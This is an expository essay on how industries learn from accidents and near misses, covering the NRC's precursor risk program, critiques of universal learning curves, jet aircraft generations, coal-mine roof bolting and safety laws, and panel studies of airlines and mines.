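
### From an event report to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A year earlier, a review committee had told the agency to use probabilistic risk assessment to analyse precursors. Analysts estimate how close each event came to core damage, rather than waiting for core damage to happen.

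Analysts start with the reports that plants must file by law whenever a safety function fails or a plant departs from the terms of its licence. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) called compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant and the penalties for concealment are severe. For the first study, covering 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors.

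Today staff at Idaho National Laboratory do the initial screening. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists what they look for, including emergency shutdowns with complications, losses of outside power, coolant leaks, and failures of safety equipment such as backup generators. They can also keep any other event they think could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports. An NRC analyst then examines the rest, often starting with a rough calculation using pessimistic assumptions to see whether an event could matter.

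If an event could have led to core damage, the analyst maps it onto an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Every path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, gives everything else its normal probability of failing, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the calculated chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

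An imaginary plant has two backup generators and loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average. Each generator has a 5% chance of failing when needed, independently of the other. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that operators will not restore power in time to save the core.

| What happened | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant lost outside power with both generators available | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.00025 |
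| The plant lost outside power with one generator already broken | 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
| One generator was broken for 73 days, and outside power stayed on | 0.03 × 0.2 × (0.005 − 0.00025) | 0.0000285 |

The first result is above zero even if both generators started, because they might fail to start next time. The same loss of power is twenty times as dangerous when one generator is already broken.

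In the third case there was no disturbance, so the analyst calculates how much the broken generator increased the chance of core damage. During those 73 days, a fifth of a year, the expected number of power losses was 0.006. Each would have had a 0.005 chance of leading to core damage, instead of the usual 0.00025. Multiplying the difference by 0.006 gives an increase of about 0.00003.

Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from the plant that melted down, shows how much a single surviving system can matter. The same earthquake and tsunami hit Daini and flooded it, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators used that line to keep all the reactors under control.

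The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million (10^−6). It calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000 (10^−3), and reports the significant ones to Congress. All three events at the imaginary plant would be precursors, and the second would be significant.

The lower threshold of one in a million can rise when a reactor has shut down. Analysts calculate what the probability of core damage would have been if that plant had lost its main ways of removing heat but its safety equipment still worked. If the result is above one in a million, it becomes the threshold. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana and the reactor shut down. Analysts put the conditional core damage probability at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18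 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) does list a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July as a precursor, at 4 in a million.

The agency also calculates a yearly index by adding up the probabilities for all the precursors in a year and dividing by the number of reactor-years. If 100 reactors ran for a year and had one event with a probability of 0.005 and nine with a probability of 0.0000285 each, the total would be 0.0053 and the index 0.53 per 10,000 reactor-years. The one serious event would account for 95% of the total. Faults that went unnoticed for a long time count again in each full year that they existed.

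Adding the probabilities gives the number of core damage accidents expected from those events, if the models are right and the events are independent. The total is not a probability, so it can exceed 1. Taylor (1992) explains in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* that the total for 1979 was 1.05 because Three Mile Island counted as 1 and the year's other precursors added 0.05.

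### The American record since 1969

Sattison reports an estimated core damage rate of 23 per 10,000 reactor-years for 1969–79 and 1.6 for 1980–81, a 14-fold drop. Analysts found more precursors per year in the second period (29 compared with 15), but these were much less severe on average.

A few events account for most of the risk in the 1970s. Taylor's memo attributes 93% of the 1975 total to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and 86% of the 1978 total to a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco in California. Nothing comparable happened in the 1980s, although minor precursors continued at much the same rate.

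The number of precursors rated at one in 10,000 or higher has continued to fall. The early figures below come from Sattison, and the later ones from the 2024 report and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019):

| Period | Precursors of at least one in 10,000 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–90 | 63 | 9.0 |
| 1991–97 | 31 | 4.4 |
| 1999–2008 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2009–14 | 7 | 1.2 |
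| 2015–24 | 2 | 0.2 |

The United States has had around 100 reactors for most of this time, so a shrinking industry explains little of the fall. Up to the end of 2018, the most recent significant precursor was a combination of faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. It accounts for about 24% of the total risk from all 292 precursors between 1999 and 2018. The NRC reports significant precursors as "abnormal occurrences", and it says no event at a commercial nuclear plant qualified as one in fiscal 2025.

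The 74 precursors of 2015–24 are the lowest total for any ten-year period, but neither their frequency nor the yearly index shows a statistically significant trend within the decade. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the decade's risk, so the index depends largely on chance. The NRC takes the lack of an increase as a sign that its oversight works. It also notes that failures of emergency diesel generators led to 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record set in 1990–92.

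Taylor credits much of the improvement after the 1970s to rules that the NRC imposed in response to Three Mile Island. For example, plants had to improve the backup system that supplies water to the steam generators, and its reliability rose by a factor of 5 to 100. Operators also received better instructions and more training on simulators, and companies worked to reduce unplanned shutdowns. But Taylor concedes that nobody can prove which of these changes caused the improvement, or divide the credit between the regulator and the industry.

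### How far to trust the precursor figures

Sattison, who worked at the laboratory that does the screening, warned against using the program's reports to judge the overall trend in risk because the methods had changed so much. That same year, Watanabe (2004) used the program's results for that purpose in *Quantitative Risk Trends Deriving from PSA-based Event Analyses* and concluded that the risk of core damage at American plants had fallen.

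For events up to 1981, analysts used one set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types, covering only four kinds of disturbance. They later sorted plants into classes, and from the 1994 events onwards they used 75 plant-specific models. When analysts added backup equipment that earlier models had left out, the calculated risk of an event could fall without any change at the plant.

The imaginary plant shows how much a single assumption can change the results. If bad maintenance broke the first generator, the same mistake may have damaged the second. Raising the second generator's chance of failing from 5% to 25% increases the conditional core damage probability fivefold, from 0.005 to 0.025. An analyst has to choose a value from limited evidence, and can't tell from the event itself whether the choice was right.

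Screening rules have changed too. In 1987 the program set aside 30 of its 63 precursors because they fell below one in a million, and from 1988 it excluded shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. In 2018 it loosened one screening criterion and dropped another in part. A quality check that year found that screeners had wrongly rejected four reports, though none turned out to be a precursor. These changes make the number of minor precursors a poor guide to safety over several decades. They matter less for serious events, which would have passed any version of the screening.

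Some near misses never received a risk estimate. In 1990 the program counted 28 precursors, but it listed another 53 events as either potentially significant but impractical to analyse, or too poorly documented. By 1997 that list was empty. The program excludes security incidents, so it cannot measure the risk of core damage from an attack. It identified one of the ten precursors in 2024, a generator failure at Waterford, from an inspection finding, without an event report from the plant.

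A precursor also enters the record only when somebody finds it. Of the 90 precursors in 2009–18 that involved faulty equipment or other weaknesses without a disturbance, 23 had existed for at least ten years, and nine of those dated from the plant's construction. The number found in a year can therefore rise because inspectors looked harder, or stay low because faults are still hidden. Analysts count at most one year of exposure for each fault, so the individual results also understate the risk from the oldest faults. The yearly index partly corrects for this.

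The most serious weakness is that a risk model may leave out a sequence of events that leads to an accident. Engineers cannot prove that their list of possible accidents is complete, however long it is. The risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 kinds of disturbance and runs to over 10,000 pages. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that about 30% of the precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010 involved something that the NRC's models did not include. Precursor analysis helped because analysts learned from real events what to add, but it could not reveal omissions that had not yet caused any trouble.

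The early analyses left out earthquakes and floods unless one struck a plant, and the NRC did not have earthquake models for all its plants until the end of 2017. Yet *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk in its own large database of precursors to causes outside the system.

Even so, the improvement in the United States after Three Mile Island is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall in the core damage rate. The averages they publish imply a somewhat smaller fall, from about 22 per 10,000 reactor-years before 1980 to 0.6 afterwards. Without Three Mile Island, the earlier figure would be about 10, still 17 times the later one. Changes in the models could account for part of that gap, but they can't explain why the 1970s had a fire like the one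 at Browns Ferry and the 1980s did not.

Their figures for other regions are cruder, because they had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities. For Japan, South Korea and India together, they estimate 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the Fukushima events of 2011 and 13.5 with them. The lower figure is close to their estimate of 1.1 for northern and western Europe and Canada, so the precursor record before the tsunami gave little sign that the risk in Japan was unusually high.

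## Separating experience from time, technology and regulation

Airlines, coal mines and nuclear plants gained experience during the same decades that they bought better equipment and came under stricter rules, and any of these changes could have lowered their accident rates. Duffey and Saull make the boldest case for experience. They argue that people in every industry learn from their mistakes in much the same way, so accident rates everywhere follow one "universal learning curve".

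### The universal learning curve

Duffey and Saull assume that each extra unit of experience removes a fixed fraction of the accidents that people could still prevent. If r is the rate at the start, m is the minimum and k sets the pace, then after accumulated exposure E

rate = m + (r − m) × e^(−E/k)

Duffey and Saull fitted this curve to about 3,000 losses worldwide of ships over 500 tonnes between 1972 and 1998. They got 0.95 + 7e^(−E/600) losses per thousand ship-years, with E in thousands of ship-years. The fitted rate starts at about 8, and its distance from the minimum halves every 416,000 ship-years. The minimum of 0.95 is an extrapolation, since the observed rate was still nearly 2.

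To compare industries, Duffey and Saull replace the accident rate with the share of its preventable part that remains, (rate − m)/(r − m), where r is the initial rate and m is the minimum. They also replace experience, E, with x, which is E divided by the experience needed to reach the minimum or, failing that, by the most that anyone has accumulated. On these scales, they say, all industries lie close to the curve e^(−3x). Their examples include American car crashes, railway accidents and coal mining, injuries in South African gold mines, heart operations in Britain, and near misses between airliners. *Errors in technological systems* (Duffey and Saull, 2003) concluded that "all the data" follow such curves, over periods of up to 200 years.

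The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the starting rate and the minimum both come from fitting the curve to each industry separately. Rescaling by them will bring almost any rate that falls and then levels off close to the same line. The constant of 3 may also have little to do with learning. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a curve with this constant has completed 95% of its fall when x reaches 1, so anyone who places x = 1 where a curve has nearly flattened will get a constant of about 3.

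Duffey and Saull's minimum accident rate is also doubtful. They put the lowest rate any industry has achieved at about one accident per 100,000 to 200,000 hours. IATA's worldwide figure of 1.27 accidents per million flights is about one per 1.6 million hours if the average flight lasts two hours, roughly a tenth of that rate. Their minimum for ship losses, 0.95 per thousand ship-years, is about one loss per 9 million hours. The minimum depends heavily on whether an analyst counts scrapes, injuries or sinkings, and on whether the hours are those of a worker or a whole ship.

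Duffey and Saull's longest record has a more basic fault. It covers 510 American ships over 500 tons that sank between 1800 and 1971, and leaves out every ship that did not sink. They measure experience by how long each lost ship had been afloat. In their sample table for the 1850s, two ships sank at age two, giving 2 losses in 4 ship-years, or a rate of 0.5. Two others sank at age twenty, giving 2 losses in 40 ship-years, or a rate of 0.05. The second rate is ten times lower only because those ships were ten times as old when they sank, so the rate would have fallen in the same way even if sailors had learned nothing.

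They also conclude that changing from sail to steam and from wood to steel had no effect on losses, because the most probable loss rate in this record has stayed the same for 200 years. By that reasoning, two centuries of experience would have had no effect either. But nobody knows how many of these ships were afloat in a given year, so the record can't show whether shipping became safer.

Duffey and Saull have better evidence on oil spills in the United States, where they could divide the number of spills from ships by the amount of oil shipped. That rate fell steeply between 1973 and 2000. But tanker design and the law on spills also changed in those years, and the curve has no term for either.

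### Why experience and time look alike

The power-law experience curve, rate = a × E^(−b), has a difficulty that no amount of careful counting removes. Suppose that exposure grows at a constant rate g, so that yearly exposure after t years is q × e^(gt). Once the early years are a small part of the total, accumulated exposure is close to

E = (q/g) × e^(gt)

Substituting this into the experience curve gives

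rate = a × (q/g)^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

Everything before the last term is constant, so the accident rate falls by the same percentage every year, roughly b times g. If traffic grows by 5% a year and b is 0.6, the rate falls by about 3% a year. The record would be the same in an industry where nobody learns from experience but outside inventions make equipment 3% safer each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* calls the two explanations "observationally equivalent" and credits Sahal with pointing this out in 1979 for production costs. A good fit to either curve is therefore not evidence against the other.

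The Duffey–Saull curve has the same problem when exposure is constant, because accumulated experience is then proportional to elapsed time. The world had about 30,000 large ships throughout the period Duffey and Saull studied, so 600,000 ship-years took about twenty years to accumulate. Their fitted curve is therefore 0.95 + 7e^(−t/20), where t is the number of years since the start.

Air travel is more informative because its growth has been uneven. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 1.8 million flights by Western-built jets in 1965, 8.3 million in 1975, 15.8 million in 1995 and 35.2 million in 2025. Traffic grew by more than 16% a year in the first of those decades, and by between 1% and 4% a year in each decade since. If it changed smoothly between the years that Airbus lists, jets had accumulated about 32 million flights by the middle of Barnett's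 first period, 1968–77, and about 900 million by the middle of his last, 2018–22. Comparing each of his periods with the one before gives:

| Period | Doublings of accumulated flights | Halvings of the risk of death | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–87 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1988–97 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1998–2007 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2008–17 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2018–22 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

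The value of b more than triples across the rows, but it would stay about the same if one experience curve described the whole record. Accumulated flights took longer and longer to double, while the risk of death kept halving about every nine years, so a steady yearly decline fits the record better than an experience curve does.

Airlines may have already learned a lot from propeller aircraft. Adding 100 million earlier flights to the total to account for this makes the rows more alike, with b between 1.2 and 2.7, but that starting point is arbitrary. Engineers who deliberately look for faults in reliability tests rarely achieve a b above 0.6, so for the experience curve to hold, experience would have had to be several times more effective in airlines than in those tests.

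Flights accumulated more slowly during the Covid-19 pandemic, but there are far too few fatal accidents in a year to show whether the accident rate fell with experience or with time. If it falls with experience and b equals 1, a year of half the normal traffic would add only about 2% to accumulated flights and lower the rate by about 2%. If it falls steadily with time, the rate would drop by about 7% in the same year. Airbus notes that the rates for the pandemic years vary widely.

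Wartime production provides clearer evidence, though about costs rather than accidents. American factories' output of military goods rose and then fell during the Second World War, which, according to the economics institute INET Oxford, made it possible to separate the effect of accumulated production from that of time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) found that the two contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. If accidents behave similarly, crediting the whole decline to experience overestimates its effect by about a factor of two.

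Researchers can also compare operators that have different amounts of experience at the same date, since these operators can buy the same equipment and often face the same rules. Where that is impossible, researchers can at least test the rival explanations directly, by checking whether accident rates differ between old and new designs or change when a law takes effect.

### Generations of jet aircraft

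Airbus sorts jets into four generations by the technology in the cockpit. The rates below are the latest ten-year averages for each:

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, warnings of high ground | 0.14 (2025) |
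| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 60, but they come from different decades, in which training, air traffic control and regulation also differed. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both were flying in 2016–25. In that period, the third generation had 3.5 times as many fatal accidents per flight as the fourth. This difference is hard to attribute to the date. The third generation also includes recent aircraft as well as ageing ones, because Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in it.

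The difference could still be due to who flies the jets. The risk of death per boarding is 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, so if older jets fly disproportionately in dangerous countries, that alone could produce a 3.5-fold difference. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The rate of 0.04 is based on only about half a dozen accidents in ten years. Like Boeing's statistics, it leaves out the 2025 Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation jet. Including that crash would raise the rate to about 0.05.

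Separating the accidents by type gives stronger evidence. The new electronic controls stop pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply, so they should mainly prevent crashes in which the crew loses control in flight. The rate of these fatal accidents is 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, while the rate at which jets veer off or overrun the runway is 60% lower. Even if better airlines caused that entire 60% drop and reduced loss-of-control crashes by the same percentage, the fourth generation's loss-of-control rate would still be over three-quarters lower than airline quality alone could explain.

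Third-generation jets show a similar pattern. Their displays and ground warnings help pilots know where they are, and they crash into terrain while under control 87% less often than second-generation jets. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fourth-generation jets had made over 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last ten years. Design therefore probably prevented many deaths, although Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

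### Roof bolts, a safer technique that did not lower the death rate

A design can be safer in every direct comparison without making an industry safer. Mark's *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)*, a history by a US government mining engineer, describes such a case.

Falling rock caused between a third and half of deaths in American underground coal mines in every decade of the twentieth century. Miners traditionally held up the roof with timber props, but these got in the way of loading machines, and machines often knocked them over. A roof bolt leaves the floor clear. It is a steel rod, usually three to six feet long, that miners anchor in a hole drilled into the roof. It ties weak layers of rock to stronger ones above, or binds several weak layers into a beam.

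Coal companies began testing roof bolts in the late 1940s, strongly encouraged by the US Bureau of Mines. In early results from five Alabama mines, roof falls killed 49 people over about five years, but only one of those deaths involved bolted roof, although miners dug 19% of the coal beneath it. The death rate per ton of coal was therefore roughly a tenth as high under bolts as under timber. In 1954 the Bureau still estimated that sections with timber were 5.5 times as deadly as those with bolts. By 1957, over half of the coal from underground bituminous mines came from beneath bolted roof.

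But the death rate from roof falls rose to its post-war peak in 1960. One reason was that bolts did not protect anyone who walked beyond the last row, where more than half of the deaths occurred. Another was that companies began to use bolts in rock too weak to hold them well.

Mine operators also economised once they trusted the bolts. One replaced five-foot bolts in rows of four with four-foot bolts in rows of three. About 6% of the newly bolted roof collapsed, which the operator considered acceptable. Another cut each row from three bolts to two because the roof usually stayed up long enough for miners to finish the job. Mark argues that operators, facing severe competition from other fuels and surface mines, spent only enough to keep the risk at a level they already tolerated. They used much of the benefit of bolting to produce coal more cheaply. Drilling the holes also exposed miners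 to silica dust, which causes lung disease, and in 1957 only 8% of the mines with bolts used water to control the dust.

The early comparisons were probably too favourable to bolting as well. The Bureau required a trial at each mine before endorsing bolting there. Crews installed bolts alongside the usual timber, removed the timber, and watched the roof for months. That degree of care could have prevented accidents with either kind of support. Comparisons of fourth-generation jets with earlier ones may be biased in the same way, if the airlines that buy the newer jets are also the most careful.

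The history of roof bolting also fits the experience curve poorly. The industry had half a century of records on roof falls, its largest cause of death, and gained more experience every year. It adopted a better technique and still made no progress against them.

### What the mine-safety laws changed

Congress passed coal-mine safety laws in 1941, 1952 and 1969. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980) tested all three with an interrupted time-series analysis, which estimates the trend in the death rate before a law and checks whether the rate departs from it afterwards. They found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate, but did not credit the 1952 law with any such effect.

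This makes a law's content and enforcement seem important, because if political attention were enough to reduce deaths, the 1952 law should have worked too. Mark calls that law weak and says it did little to tighten regulation. The effect of the 1941 law is harder to isolate because it came just before the country went to war, during a rapid change from loading coal by hand to loading it by machine. For the years before 1969, *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*, by the Cry Wolf Project, a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a study that found no decline in death rates among underground miners from 1950 onwards.

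The 1969 Act gave federal inspectors much greater powers and made detailed standards compulsory. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections under the Act lowered death and injury rates, while fines had a negligible effect. It also found that injuries became more frequent when mines sped up production.

*The Road to Zero* (Mark, 2024) gives the clearest account of what changed, based on the official reports on fatal roof falls in 1968 and in 1975–76. At mines with more than 15 employees, 58% of the fatal falls in 1968 involved blatant breaches of well-known rules, mostly people working under unsupported roof. Many of the dead were foremen or experienced miners. By 1975–76, 35% of the fatal falls involved such breaches. A miner's risk of dying in such a breach had fallen by about four-fifths, and the risk of dying in a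 roof fall while following the rules had halved. Overall, an underground miner's risk of dying in a roof fall was a third of what it had been eight years earlier.

The shift to surface mining cannot explain this decline, because Mark's figures cover only underground mines, whose workforce grew by almost 50% over the period. The closure of small mines explains a little of it. In 1968 small mines accounted for 10% of the hours worked underground but 31% of the deaths from roof falls. By 1975–76 their share of the hours had fallen below 4%. If the death rates in small and large mines had not changed, this shift would have lowered the combined rate by about 14%, whereas it actually fell by two-thirds.

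New equipment explains some of the rest. From 1972 the Bureau required steel canopies over the operators of machines at the coal face. Mark estimates that canopies could have saved 15 of the 61 people killed by roof falls at the larger mines in 1968, but only half of the machines that needed them had them by the end of 1974. According to Mark, miners who followed the rules became safer mostly because mining companies made heavier use of existing techniques. The companies installed about 0.23 roof bolts per ton of coal mined under bolts in 1968 and at least 0.32 in 1973, using methods they had known for twenty years.

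The effect of the Act is harder to separate from the effect of the disaster that led to it. Companies began making changes soon after the Farmington explosion of November 1968, while Congress was still debating. The government was slow to enforce the law. In two districts that auditors examined, inspectors carried out only about a quarter of the required inspections in 1970.

Disasters can also change behaviour without new laws. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that underground coal mines become safer and less productive after a disaster in the same state. The lost production was worth 2.51 times as much as the gain in safety, on standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury. So some of the fall in deaths after Farmington might have happened without any new law. But the improvement lasted for decades, which is easier to explain by permanent rules than by the shock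 of one explosion.

The evidence that later legislation improved safety is weaker. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that no reliable evidence shows the 1977 mine-safety act made mines safer. Deaths kept falling after 1977, but without the sudden change in trend that followed the 1969 act, so the law's effect is hard to separate from that of better machinery.

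Machinery became more important as breaches of the rules became rarer. From the 1970s, manufacturers fitted roof-bolting machines with arms that held up the roof while miners installed the bolts. Miners no longer had to set temporary props by hand, a task that had killed nine people in 1975–76. Large collapses were still about as deadly in the late 1990s as they had been twenty years earlier. Between 2005 and 2013, mines roughly quadrupled their use of cable bolts, which are flexible enough to install even when they are longer than the tunnel is high. The number of large roof falls dropped by 70% over the same period.

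### Laws and designs as stored experience

A defender of the experience curve can accept all this evidence and still argue that laws and designs are how an industry retains what it has learned. Miners retire and pilots forget, but a rule about the spacing of roof bolts remains, and so does a control system that prevents a stall. On this view, regulation is one of the ways experience reduces accidents, so the two are not competing explanations.

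The history of roof control largely supports the reply. The Bureau of Mines had studied roof falls since the early twentieth century, and by the late 1920s it was urging every mine to adopt a systematic roof-support plan. The 1969 Act turned that advice into law. Aircraft makers likewise aimed their new systems at the types of crash that had killed the most people. Without the accidents, legislators and engineers would have known less about what to prevent.

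But if that reply is right, experience alone does not lower the accident rate. The coal industry knew the lesson for about forty years before most mines acted on it. In 1960 the trade magazine *Coal Age* wrote that nearly all mines could halve their accidents from falls by applying well-known principles. The death rate fell when the government forced mines to apply them, and the timing depended on an explosion and a vote in Congress.

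Some improvements also depended on knowledge from outside the industry. Third-generation jets used digital electronics, which airlines had not invented. In 1971 the chemical company Du Pont, working with US Steel, developed a fast-setting resin that helped roof bolts grip weak rock better. Engineers needed mining experience to see what the resin was good for, but more hours underground would not have produced it. If a defender of the theory counts even these inventions as stored experience, every improvement supports the theory and no accident record could ever contradict it.

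A more modest version of the claim still holds. People learn from accidents and near misses what to fix, and the accident rate falls if somebody has the means and authority to fix it. Fixing a problem could take a long time even when the remedy was familiar. American bituminous coal mines had their first year without a death from a roof fall in 2016, almost ninety years after the Bureau began to recommend roof-support plans.

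## Which companies became safer after accidents and near misses

Between 1957–60 and 1981–86, the accident rate fell at all eleven large American airlines for which Haunschild and Sullivan give figures for both periods. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 accidents per million departures to 3.3, and Delta's from 10.9 to 1.6. Better aircraft and stricter rules could have helped all of them, so researchers isolate learning by testing whether companies that had more accidents, or different kinds of accidents, improved more than the rest.

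### How a panel study works

A panel study follows many companies over many years. In a typical one, the researcher fits an equation like this:

accident rate of a company in a given year = b × (its accidents in earlier years) + c × (its size, age and profits) + (a constant for that company) + (a constant for that year)

The company's constant accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as routes through bad weather. The year's constant accounts for anything that changed for every company, such as a new law. If b is negative, companies that had accidents went on to have lower accident rates than their usual record and the industry's trend would predict. Suppose most airlines improve from 5 accidents per million flights to 4, while otherwise similar airlines that have just had an accident improve from 5 to 3. The equation attributes half of the second group's improvement to the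 shared trend and half to learning.

A company's b may be negative because it found and fixed a fault or because inspectors visited more often, and we can't tell which from b alone.

### Varied accidents taught airlines more than repeated ones

Haunschild and Sullivan followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. The airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents, where an incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have. The outcome was their combined number per 100,000 departures, which averaged 4.07. For each year, they looked at the airline's events over the previous three years and gave the most recent ones the most weight.

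The number of past events had little effect. One more recent event lowered an airline's later rate by about 0.04 per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average. The variety of causes mattered much more. Two people sorted the causes of every event into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds, and the researchers then calculated

variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39.

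Airlines with one standard deviation more variety in the causes of individual events later had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. For variety across all of an airline's recent events, the reduction was 1.66, or two-fifths. But this second measure is hard to separate from the number of events (the correlation is 0.82), because an airline with only one event has little chance to score highly.

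Airlines learned much less from repeating the same type of error. In general, an airline that had often made one type of error was no less likely to make it again. But for events with a single cause, each earlier error of a type reduced later errors of that type by about 16%.

Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes force an airline to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. In 1995 a Delta flight attendant was badly hurt in turbulence after failing to sit down, and an airline can easily blame an accident like that on one person. A Southwest accident in 1997 had six causes, including birds in an engine, a badly handled rejected takeoff, an evacuation that a flight attendant ordered without telling the captain, and a lack of joint crew training. Pilot errors became less common at airlines with varied events, but Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that investigators may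 also have become less inclined to blame pilots.

Variety helped airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft, but not those with mixed fleets. Mixed-fleet airlines improved as the whole industry flew more miles, perhaps because they learned from other airlines or because technology and regulation improved. The largest carriers were the only airlines for which variety clearly made no difference. They already had the lowest rate, 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 at medium-sized regional airlines. Since the largest carriers fly most passengers, learning from variety probably explains little of the fall in the average passenger's risk.

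Airlines reported incidents inconsistently, and a new government computer system greatly increased the number of reports from 1984. These problems matter less for accidents, which are hard to hide. When the researchers analysed accidents alone, one standard deviation more variety still lowered the later rate by about a fifth.

### The near misses that airlines acted on

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious signs of danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. Airlines did not improve after near misses that seemed harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. The study used data from 1990 to 2007 on 64 US airlines, according to a press release on Newswise.

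Madsen attributes the result to people's tendency to ignore near misses that end well, which psychologists have tested in experiments. Another possible explanation is that the study measured learning by later accidents, and an aircraft that rolls a short way may rarely contribute to one. An airline could stop every such event and still have almost the same accident rate. Airlines also have to choose which errors to pursue, because crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights, according to Madsen.

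Airlines seem to learn most from causes that they can control. Kim and Rhee (2017), in *How airlines learn from airline accidents*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2014 and found that accident rates were later lower where investigators had attributed a larger share of the causes to the airline. When Haunschild and Sullivan dropped 516 events with causes largely outside the airline's control, such as turbulence or air traffic control errors, the effect of variety of causes within an event grew by more than half. This is better evidence of learning than a general improvement would be, because airlines that were just lucky after a bad run should have been lucky with turbulence too.

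### Coal mines after a death

The largest reported effect comes from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*.

| Earlier event | Change in the likelihood of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
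|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then faded and was gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5–3% lower | Strongest after three or four years, then faded |

The small effect on other mines could prevent many more deaths than the large effect on a single mine, because it applies to the whole industry. There were about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. Madsen estimates that an average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so lowering its risk by 85% for two years would prevent about 0.007 accidents. Even at a mine ten times as dangerous, it would prevent only about 0.07.

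The effect on other mines is also harder to measure. It reaches every mine in the country, so researchers can easily confuse it with other national changes. Madsen thinks the delay of three or four years reflects tighter regulation after the accident. If so, companies may have learned less from each other than the figure suggests.

Staff turnover may explain why lessons from accidents fade in mines. About 37% of workers leave each year. If every worker were equally likely to leave, only 10% of those present at an accident would still work there five years later (0.63^5). The real share is probably higher, since new recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving miners. The turnover explanation is Madsen's opinion, and his data could not show why or how the mines improved.

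### Rockets and railways

Failed and successful rocket launches are easy to count, so researchers can compare how much organisations learn from each. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly.

One plausible reason is that people study failures much more closely than successes. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

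Launch organisations can forget even lessons they took seriously. According to The Space Review, faulty wiring destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986. Special teams then inspected the wiring of existing rockets and generally found much to criticise. The industry tested how insulation wears and developed new tools and procedures to protect the wires. Twelve years later, another rocket failed because of the same type of problem.

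Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railway learned mainly from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for. When the rate was far from that level, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from other railways.

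Kim and Rhee's result for airlines does not fit this pattern easily, because airlines that fell short of their targets learned more from accidents that investigators had blamed on the airline itself. Companies in trouble may look for lessons outside the company in one industry and inside it in another, or the two studies' results may differ because one measured costs and the other accident rates.

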